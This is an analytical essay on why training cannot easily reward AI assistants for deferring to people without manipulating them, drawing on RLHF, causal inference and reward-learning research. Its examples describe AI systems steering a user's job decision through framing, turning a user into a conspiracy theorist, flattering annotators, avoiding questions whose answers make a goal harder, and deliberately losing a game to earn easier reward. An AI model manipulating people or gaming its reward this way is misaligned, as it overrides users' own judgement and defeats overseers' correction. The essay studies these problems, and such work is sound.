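# Why non-manipulative deference by AI systems lacks an observable training signal

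## Deference, influence and what a training signal must be

An AI system defers to a person when it acts on that person's decision even where the system would have decided otherwise. This is useful for safety because a person can still overrule the system if developers have got its goals wrong. But the systems that now take instructions also talk to the people who give them, so an assistant can shape a decision in conversation and then carry it out exactly as instructed. If the shaping bypassed or undermined the person's own judgement, it was manipulation, and the deference that followed is worth little. The desirable kind is non-manipulative deference, meaning deference to a decision that the system did not produce by manipulation. Developers instil behaviour through training, which uses a signal to make some behaviours more likely. The signal is a number or label computed from things somebody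 can record. It is far from clear that such a signal exists for non-manipulative deference.

### Deference as a research problem

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) list deference among twenty-nine research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They describe a system that actively defers to people on certain decisions, possibly even when it better understands what is right or what those people will later prefer. In their analogy, Dr Betty is confident that her bedridden patient, Allan, should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires her to ask him first, even though she expects him to refuse, and she may not slip the drug in with his other medicines.

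Critch and Krueger tie this to corrigibility, the property of a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They argue that to stay corrigible over time, a system would have to seek correction as well as accept it. They also warn against too much deference. If the AI that runs a city's electrical grid shuts down the grid because one person told it to, many people could die.

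Another entry in the same report, on inferring what people believe, gives two rules a system might follow. It could defer when the person is more likely to be right than it is, or when the person will later think it should have deferred. The rules conflict when the person is wrong but still wants the final say, perhaps as a policy of keeping humans in control.

Critch and Krueger's entry on deference doesn't address manipulation, though their entry on models of human cognition warns that such models could be used to manipulate people. The omission matters because Dr Betty could influence Allan's decision and still satisfy the law. She could truthfully tell him about two patients who refused and had a dreadful night, then defer to him when he says yes. The rule about what the person will later believe seems especially easy to exploit, since a system that can shape beliefs can lead Allan to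 think afterwards that it deferred just when it should have.

### Ana's three answers

Ana has an offer of a better-paid job in a city four hours away. She asks her AI assistant, which can use her email and her bank account, whether to take it. The assistant starts with the salary and the promotion that might follow, calls staying "the comfortable option", and mentions her father's poor health only in the last line. Everything it says is true. Ana says she'll go. The assistant accepts the offer, gives notice on her flat and books a van.

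Requests like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, each with a different user. An automatic classifier marked roughly 6% of them as people asking what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of those concerned work and careers. People also seem to act on the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites a finding by Luettgau and colleagues that people report following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But it also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

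Now suppose the following about Ana.

- She says now that she will move.
- Had the assistant given her the same facts in a flat order, with no label on staying, she would have said no. This is her counterfactual preference: what she would have chosen had the AI not exerted the influence in question.
- Given a month, a talk with her father and an account of how the reply had steered her, she would settle on asking the employer for a start in six months, and going then. This is her endorsed preference: what she would stand by after reflection, with the relevant information and knowledge of how she was influenced.

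Deferring to what she says means accepting the offer. Deferring to the counterfactual preference means declining it, and deferring to the endorsed preference means writing to the employer about dates.

Without the assistant's influence, Ana's "no" would have come from a dread of moving that she has given in to before and regretted, so her counterfactual preference is not necessarily her real one. Removing the influence leaves the other flaws in her decision in place. The endorsed preference corrects those flaws, but somebody must decide how much reflection counts and on what information. Also, an assistant that acts on its own estimate of what Ana would endorse, against what she has just told it, is doing what Dr Betty is not permitted to do.

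Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem more generally. In their model, a person can be in one of several "cognitive states" $\theta$, which cover beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good by one function and bad by another, and somebody has to choose which function counts. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant could follow her earlier wish instead of her later one, but always doing so would lock her into a preference she may have had good reason to drop.

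### Why the standard cannot be "no influence"

One might hope to avoid the choice by forbidding influence altogether. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give this idea an exact form. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be a policy of never doing anything. The system influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

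that is, if the person's cognitive states over $H$ steps follow a different distribution than they would have followed had the system done nothing. When the researchers required a system to leave this distribution untouched, inaction was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. Teaching and therapy fail the test at once, since changing the person is the point of them.

Ana's case shows the same thing on a small scale. If the assistant tells her that rents in the new city would use up most of her raise, and she changes her mind, it has influenced her, which is what she asked for. Any reply also involves some framing, because some fact has to come first.

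A cruder baseline would count any change from a person's starting state as harm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) rejects this baseline because people also change without anybody manipulating them, often for the better, as when the news updates their beliefs. So the standard has to distinguish the influence of the rent figure from that of the phrase "the comfortable option". Different definitions of manipulation make this distinction by the influencer's incentives or intent, by how covert the influence is, or by the harm it does.

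### How training from feedback works

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large untuned model that received the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Lambert's account centres on a three-step recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT.

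Developers first train the model to predict good replies piece by piece, using about ten thousand examples, most of them written by people. This supervised training teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing the text.

Next come comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one. A further model, the preference model (or reward model), learns to predict these picks and gives any reply a single score. The usual assumption, which *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) writes out, is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and replies $a_1$ and $a_2$ with scores $r$, the probability that an annotator prefers $a_1$ is

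$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x,a_2) - r(x,a_1)\big)}.$$

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. If the steering reply to Ana scores 2 and the flat one scores 1, the formula predicts that annotators will pick the steering reply about 73% of the time. Training fits the scores to the annotators' choices. If 73% of annotators pick the steering reply, the best-fitting scores are about one point apart, regardless of why the annotators liked it.

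The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a large set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

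where $y$ is the reply and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it began; a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. Developers need the penalty because, as Lambert puts it, the reward is at best a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a model that optimises a proxy too hard ends up with replies that score well and serve people badly.

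The penalty probably does little to reduce manipulation in particular, because it measures the distance between distributions over text, not the text's effect on Ana. If the starting model already writes replies that steer her, another such reply adds almost nothing to the penalty. The starting model may already do this, since models trained on internet text seem to pick up manipulative habits from it, according to Carroll, Chan and colleagues.

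Developers have added to the recipe since 2022. Lambert describes many rounds of training instead of one, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses verifiable rewards, where the developer can check the answer to a maths problem or run the code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rating each reply on several weighted signals, including whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The judge can also be a model. To reduce flattery in relationship advice, Anthropic built artificial scenarios, sampled two replies from Claude for each, and had a separate instance of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. None of these additions lets a developer check Ana's "yes" the way they can check the answer to a maths problem.

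In the standard set-up, prompts come from a fixed dataset and the reply has no effect on the next prompt. But the reply can still influence the annotators, who read it before giving their verdict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that this brings the method close to optimising people's final preferences, whatever produced them. A reply can then get a better verdict by flattering the annotator, sounding authoritative or leaving something out.

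### What the signal has to do

A signal for non-manipulative deference has to meet two conditions. A developer must be able to compute it from a record $D$, which might hold the transcript, a rating, a later interview or the model's internal activations. And the signal $s$ must put behaviour in the right order:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(D) \mid \text{no manipulation}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[s(D) \mid \text{manipulation}\big].$$

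The inequality should hold for the same request, at least on average over training. It also has to hold for the total reward, after the developer has added the other components. A bad signal can outweigh a sound one that has a small weight. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, when new signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the influence of the signal that had kept flattery in check.

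Ratings easily meet the first condition, but it is doubtful that they meet the second, even when every rating is sincere. Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first showing earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing earns +100. By the third showing, the total is higher than if the system had left him alone, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's honest reactions over any horizon longer than two steps will always turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

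A signal built on counterfactual or endorsed preferences would give better rankings, if anyone could compute it. How far it is from being computable depends on which kind of preference it uses.

No one can observe what Ana would have said to the flat version of the reply, because she read the other version, and more funding can't change that. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its own data, where transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

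Ana's view after reflection can be observed, at least roughly. Somebody can ring her in six months, explain how the reply steered her and ask whether she stands by the move. Anthropic proposes similar follow-up interviews, though without the explanation. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even plain comparisons between two replies are expensive and slow to collect at scale, so the expense of such interviews is a serious problem. Ana's answer would also arrive long after the training run it was meant for, and would come from somebody who has since made a life in the new city. In one version of Alice's story, the assistant soothes away her worries about her health and she ends up truly satisfied with her fast food, so an interviewer who reached her then would record an endorsement.

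The effect of a framing is observable only on average. Suppose a researcher randomly gives a thousand people with job offers the steering reply and another thousand the flat one, and 60% of the first group say they will move, against 45% of the second. The steering reply raised the share by about 15 percentage points. Nobody can tell whether Ana, who was in the first group, was swayed by the reply or would have chosen to move anyway, so researchers can use the trial to grade a style of reply but not to label her conversation. Even the average effect needs interpreting, because a trial of the rent figure would also show a shift.

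## Why a record of the conversation cannot show what the person would otherwise have chosen

We cannot see how Ana would have answered the flat reply, and statisticians face the same problem in medicine. They define two potential outcomes for each person. Here $Y(1)$ is Ana's choice if she reads the steering reply, and $Y(0)$ is her choice if she reads the flat one. The effect of the steering on her is the difference between the two, but only one of them ever happens. A textbook section, *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives for another four years. With the new surgery she would have died after one year, but nobody can learn this by watching her. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, after work by Rubin in 1974 and Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

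For a training signal, the argument runs as follows.

1. A transcript contains one version of the reply and the person's answer to it. So it contains $Y(1)$ or $Y(0)$, never both.
2. Perhaps the steering changed Ana's mind, so that $Y(1)$ is "go" and $Y(0)$ is "stay". Or perhaps she would have gone anyway, and both are "go". The transcript can be word for word the same in either case.
3. A signal computed from the transcript gives identical transcripts identical scores. It therefore can't penalise the assistant for changing Ana's mind and spare it when she would have gone anyway.

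A longer transcript may contain clues about what Ana would otherwise have chosen. If she wrote earlier that she dreaded moving, a rater might guess that she would have stayed. But the guess assumes a link between such remarks and choices, and a developer can test that link only on people who got the flat reply, so the result is a probability for people who resemble Ana.

An online statistics text, *4.30 Summary*, lists assumptions that would let a developer infer the missing outcome for a single case. Under unit homogeneity, a different person would have responded just as Ana did. Temporal stability means that it doesn't matter when she reads a reply, and causal transience means that the effect of one reply wears off before she reads the next. If both held, a developer could show her the flat version next week and take her answer as $Y(0)$. These assumptions are reasonable for a light switch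 but poor for persuasion, since Ana remembers what she read and may have told her friends that she is leaving. The text's alternative is randomisation, which recovers an average over many people.

### Two games with the same answers

Manipulation can leave no trace in people's answers, however many are collected. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a pair of small games in which this happens. A person has one of three equally likely preferences, $L \in \{0, 1, 2\}$. The system first decides whether to manipulate the person, then hears a report $H$ of what they want, then picks one of three matching actions. Without manipulation, the report is always accurate in both games. In one game, which we can call the shifting world, manipulation moves every report one place along. In the other, the accurate world, people report their preferences correctly even after the system has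 tried to manipulate them.

With Ana's options as labels, the reports after manipulation look like this:

| What the person wants | Report in the shifting world | Report in the accurate world |
|---|---|---|
| Stay (0) | Go now | Stay |
| Go now (1) | Go later | Go now |
| Go later (2) | Stay | Go later |

In the shifting world, the probability of any report $h$ is

$$P(H = h) = P(L = h - 1 \bmod 3) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

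and in the accurate world it is $P(L = h)$, which is also $\tfrac{1}{3}$. For $n$ people who answer independently, every possible sequence of reports has probability $3^{-n}$ in both worlds. So no function of the reports can separate the worlds, whether it is an average, a neural network or a panel of experts. A detector that reads the reports will raise the alarm equally often in both, which makes its true positive rate equal to its rate of false alarms. Even a comparison group of people whom the system left alone wouldn't help, as their reports split evenly too.

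Yet when the system acts on the reports, everyone gets what they want in the accurate world and no one does in the shifting world. No rule for reading the reports can succeed reliably in both worlds, because for any given report, the right action in one is wrong in the other. Any rule's success rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 100%.

Carey and Everitt use the games to criticise cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the system tries to maximise the person's utility but must infer it from what the person does. Manipulation carries a bonus in the games, so a system that knew which world it was in would do best to manipulate the person and then correct for the distortion. A CIRL system doesn't know, so its policy depends on its prior, the probability it gives each world at the start. Its expected utility is above $\tfrac{2}{3}$ if the prior favours the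 true world, but $-\tfrac{2}{3}$ if it favours the wrong one, which is worse than the zero it would get by shutting down. More reports won't correct a bad prior, because they are equally probable in both worlds.

(There seems to be a slip in the example. The policy that Carey and Everitt give as optimal for the accurate world would suit a person whose reports manipulation moves by two places. The argument survives, because a shift of two places also leaves the reports uniform, and again no single correction works in both worlds.)

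The proposed alternative is to leave the person alone and then do what they say. This gets $\tfrac{2}{3}$ in both worlds and needs no prior. It also keeps the person in charge, which the CIRL policy doesn't do even when its guess is right. In another example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. This serves the user well because the chatbot has worked out how the manipulation distorts the request. If the user came to want simply to be obeyed, the same policy would have an expected utility of −1.

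The games do rely on the three preferences being equally common. Suppose instead that 70% of people report that they want to go now, 20% that they want to go later, and 10% that they want to stay. A developer who knew that most people in this position want to stay would become suspicious, but without that knowledge, the reports fit both worlds. In the accurate world, the reported shares are the true ones. In the shifting world, 70% want to stay, 20% want to go now, and 10% want to go later. Knowing what people want when nobody is influencing them would distinguish the two worlds, but the developer lacked that knowledge in the first place.

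### What each definition would have to measure

The safe policy is easy to state in the games because one of the system's moves is labelled "manipulate", but replies to Ana have no such label. To reward the safe policy, a developer has to know which replies count as manipulation, which depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

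A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. To find one, a developer draws a causal diagram of the training set-up and looks for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through a person's beliefs or preferences. Training on approval has such a path, through the annotators, but the path is the same for the flat reply and the steering one. So the criterion can count against a training method, but it can't rank two replies. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system may not act on an incentive, and that an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

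They use "intent" to mean that one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. A formal version by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner requires that the system had alternatives and that none was better according to its own world model and utility function. Nobody can directly observe a language model's world model or utility function. A more practical test, drawing on work by Kenton and colleagues, is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts to keep its influence. A developer could train copies of the assistant with simulated users who ignore the phrase "the comfortable option", and check whether the assistant switches to another phrase that works. This is at least feasible, because a developer can restart a model from the same state, which nobody can do with Ana.

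But *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that definitions based on intention fit AI poorly, because manipulation can emerge without anybody intending it. This would be true of an assistant that picked up the phrase "the comfortable option" because annotators happened to like it. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, defends a definition closer to intent, though for deception rather than manipulation in general. On this account, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to hold a false belief, believes the opposite itself, and acts from states that function as a desire to cause the false belief and an expectation of doing so. Berger objects that purely behavioural definitions include simple and less dangerous cases, and give researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. That seems right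 about deception that could lead to large-scale harm, but the definition helps less with Ana, who was told nothing untrue and may hold no false belief.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people may not measure it well, because they can be wrong about how a system works and the question itself can prompt them to say that it influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest using people's understanding of the system as a proxy, but admit that such understanding is hard to achieve. They think covertness probably belongs in the definition of manipulation, because a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent and coerced if they don't. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, replies that advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what is going on. Ana's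 case favours Tarsney's view, since she could notice the phrase, find it a little pushy and still feel its pull, and it would be odd to call that coercion.

Judging harm also requires knowing the missing outcome. In a definition by Richens and colleagues, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this to Ana requires knowing how her life would have gone after the flat reply and what counts as better off. One approach replaces the first unknown with an estimate of people's "natural shifts", the changes they would undergo without the system. But "without the system" is ambiguous. For a recommender, it could mean random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. For Ana, it could mean a flat reply, a talk with a friend or no advice. Each choice can give a different answer and involves a judgement about which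 influences on a person are acceptable.

### Tarsney's test

Tarsney tries to define manipulation without relying on the system's mental states or on other people's judgements about what is good for Ana. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has been presented with all the available relevant information and given enough time to deliberate. Tarsney doesn't assume that she then reasons well or reaches the truth, because researchers must be able to put people in these conditions and see what they decide. The conditions are close to those for an endorsed preference, though they don't explicitly include an account of how the reply steered her.

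The test requires measuring what people choose at baseline, what they choose after the system's output, and what they endorse under the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. Because the definition uses the phrase "tends to", the test can rely on averages over many people and doesn't need the missing outcome for each individual. Tarsney estimates that this would still take thousands of hours of human work for even a single model, and calls it "not remotely realistic to do at scale", partly because developers can cheaply fine-tune one model into many variants. The proposed workaround is to collect the measurements about once per generation of AI and use them to train a separate system that assesses statements. That system would also be a proxy, trained on the kinds of influence that the researchers had thought to measure.

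Even if the measurements were easy to make, another difficulty would remain. Under semi-ideal conditions Ana would ask for a later start, so whether the steering reply was manipulative depends on how she would then rank going now against staying. If she would rather go now than not go at all, the reply counts as non-manipulative, although it influenced her in exactly the same way either way. Tarsney accepts this and judges by outcome. Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes influence that bypasses rational deliberation, which concerns process and is closer to the sense used so far here. Tarsney objects that somebody who acts on trustworthy advice without thinking it over also bypasses deliberation, and that there is nothing wrong with that. The objection is fair, but a system trained on Tarsney's measure could steer people toward any choice they would later be glad to have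 made, which is very different from deferring to them.

### What people assume when they judge one another

A sceptic could reply that this argument would also imply that people can't detect manipulation in one another, yet they often do. Ana's sister can watch a salesman at work and say with some confidence that Ana didn't really want the car, though she too cannot see what Ana would have chosen without him.

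*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The behaviour is the policy $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of $R$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

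Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, provided the programming language is a reasonable one. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as a person who wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, or a person whose only want at each moment is to do whatever she is doing. Also, for any sensible pair $(p, R)$ there is a pair $(-p, -R)$ of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the exact opposite and reliably picks what is worst by her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones.

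Their poker example makes the sign flip more plausible. Alice holds a full house, and Bob is betting as if he had a better hand. She calls. She may be trying to win money and relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

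They also apply the framework to manipulation, and here the problem gets worse. They assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour in every situation, with and without the system's interference. In Ana's case this would mean that the developer had somehow obtained $Y(0)$ as well as $Y(1)$, and knew that she says no to the flat reply and yes to the steering one. Three explanations still fit:

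- She is rational throughout, and what she wants really does depend on which reply she has read.
- The steering reply overrode her judgement, but by luck it pushed her to what she now wants.
- The steering reply overrode her judgement, and she still wants to stay.

A developer who could see both of Ana's answers would know that the reply influenced her, but not whether it taught her something or manipulated her.

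Ana's sister overcomes this problem because she already has beliefs about what people are likely to want and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of them, since people's judgements of one another often agree and observation alone can't produce that agreement. The agreement is far from perfect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The sceptic is right that inference is possible, and Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. But it does mean that a developer has to put the assumptions in by hand, and that the signal will be only as good as those assumptions.

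Some assumptions would make Ana's counterfactual preference identifiable, at least as a probability. For example, the developer could assume that she would have chosen as similar people do when no assistant has advised them. This works while such people exist, but it gets weaker as more people consult an assistant before they decide. Personalised replies weaken it further. If an assistant has learned that the word "comfortable" works on people who are ashamed of being timid, matching people by age, job and salary may miss the one trait that matters. The law has a related problem. Carroll and colleagues cite Willis's argument that courts can't ask how a reasonable person would take an advertisement that a company aimed at one individual at one moment of her day.

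The developer could also ask Ana what she intends before the conversation starts, and assume that her intention would have lasted without it. But she came for advice because she was undecided, and a reply that gives her the rent figure can legitimately change her mind. Her earlier intention may also have been influenced by last week's conversation with the same assistant.

Or the developer could assume it knows how influence distorts people's answers, which amounts to knowing which of Carey and Everitt's worlds it is in. People know a lot about flattery, false urgency and guilt because they have spent their lives among others who use them. Tarsney argues that mild manipulation between humans is tolerable because people expect it and adjust for it, and because nobody is so much cleverer than everyone else that the adjustment fails. People have no comparable feel for how AI systems might influence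 them. Training on approval also reinforces whatever earns approval, including tactics nobody has identified, and Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may use manipulative strategies that its designers don't understand.

For the endorsed preference, the useful assumption is that people who were manipulated will object once they learn how it was done. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for recommender systems, where a platform could ask users beforehand how much time they would like to spend on it, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This seems the most promising of the assumptions, because someone can actually ask people whether they object. It fails if the influence has also changed the person's later judgement, as when the assistant soothed away Alice's worries about fast food.

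## Formal proposals for putting the human's answer beyond the AI's influence

An AI system's influence can change both Ana's answer and her later opinion of how she reached it. Several researchers have therefore tried to write objectives under which a system gains nothing by influencing her, so that nobody has to detect the influence afterwards. The proposals are mostly mathematical, and their experiments use small grid puzzles and simulated users.

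*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. If a person supplies the goal, the agent can optimise that person's feedback, and it gets more reward when the goal is easier to satisfy.

### A child asks what to become

During a run, the agent takes actions $a$ and receives observations $o$, which together form a history $h_n = a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n$. A reward function $R$ gives each complete history a number. A reward-learning process $\rho$ maps a history to a probability distribution over reward functions, written $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$.

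In the paper's running example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent, whose answer decides the choice. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function $R_D$ gives a reward of 1. The learning rule stays the same throughout, but whether it is a good rule depends on the child's prior $\xi$, the probabilities the child initially assigns to each parent's possible answers.

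Suppose the child knows that its parents agree, and thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely. Then the right career is already a fact about the world, and asking either parent reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments $\mu$ (here, to what the parents would say), such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

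The agent's actions affect how much it finds out about $\mu$. They don't affect which reward function goes with $\mu$.

Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, it chooses its career, so it asks its mother and collects 10 instead of 1. This process is riggable. A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent can expect to end up with is the same whatever it does. In symbols, for any history so far $h_m$, the sum

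$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n), \qquad e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R,$$

must not depend on the policy $\pi$. For this child it does, since the sum is $R_B$ if the child asks its mother and $R_D$ if it asks its father.

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it might have. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, asking her is worse for a future banker, who gets 9 instead of 10, and for a future doctor, who gets 0 instead of 1. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to accept a guaranteed loss like this one under every goal it might have. Agents with unriggable processes never accept such a loss.

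Finally, suppose the parents make up their minds independently, so that all four combinations of answers have probability ¼. Either parent will say "banker" half the time, so the child cannot change the odds by choosing whom to ask, and the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the answer.

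1. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it is certain that banking is right. This world is one of the two that remain possible, so banking must be right in it.
2. If the child asks its father and hears "doctor", it is certain that medicine is right. This world is again one of the two that remain, so medicine must be right in it.
3. No rule $\eta$ can make both true.

In that world, the child's choice of parent decides its career, although the child can't tell in advance which way.

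### Throwing a game of chess

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose an agent is about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white or black, and it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can press a button that swaps the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Pressing the button doesn't change the odds, because the agent will be rewarded for a white win half the time either way. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the button and then deliberately loses.

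Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process can be matched with an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. The matching process has the same expected reward function after every history, in a world that produces the same observations with the same probabilities, so the agent's best policy is the same.

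Uninfluenceability guarantees that the agent cannot change its goal, but not that the goal is sensible. One can redescribe the chess game so that a hidden fact fixes in advance which colour the agent should want to win, and the button changes how the coin lands. The agent sees the same coin results with the same frequencies as before, and it still presses the button and deliberately loses, but the process is now uninfluenceable. No one could use a record of games to tell the two descriptions apart, because they differ only in how the coin would have landed had the agent acted differently.

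### Asking what the answer would have been

A counterfactual can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote an hour ago cannot change that reward. If the agent must maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but it cannot learn from that note what somebody else would have written.

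To build this into a learning process, the designer picks a default policy $\pi$ and defines the right reward function as the one the original process would have produced under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and on the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a grid of twelve squares. A pile of money lies just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square away and the mother two, and each turn lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent counts both careers as equally likely to be right. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the right career is whichever one she would name. They trained both kinds of agent 1,000 times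 under each prior.

| What the agent knows beforehand | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: 4.9 by its own count, −0.1 in fact | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 by its own count, 2.45 in fact | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
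| The parents agree, but on what is unknown | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The ordinary agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking them, because an answer would replace its uncertainty with a goal that yields little reward. An assistant with the same structure would avoid asking Ana a question if her answer was likely to make its job harder. The last row shows that the counterfactual agent can still learn from other people. It asks the father because his answer is good evidence of what the mother would say.

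The counterfactual agent does well partly because the researchers scored both agents by the mother's answer. If they had made walking to the father the default policy, the father's answer would have been correct, and so would the ordinary agent in the third row. The designer therefore decides whose answer counts by choosing the default policy.

The designer also has to supply the answer, or at least good probabilities for it. In the grid, the agent starts with an accurate prior over what the parents would say. With Ana, the default might be the flat reply, and the agent would need to know how she would have answered it, but no transcript contains that answer. Armstrong and colleagues accept that much has to be worked out rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly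 be riggable. This is awkward for deference, since one reason to want a deferential system is that people can correct mistakes they notice late.

### When the preferences themselves move

The counterfactual construction suits a person whose preferences hold still while the agent finds out about them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the preferences change. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made step by step, in which an action moves the world from one state to another and earns a reward. Their extension, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, consists of

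$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $\Theta$ the set of the person's cognitive states. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state, so an action can change both the world and the reward function by which the person judges it.

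Bob's −100 for the first conspiracy theory and +100 for each later one come from two such states, natural and converted. He also scores the steps in which the system leaves him alone, at +10 in his natural state and −100 once converted. If each step counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, showing him theories for $H$ steps earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200,$$

while leaving him alone earns $10H$, so the gain from influence grows by 90 with every further step.

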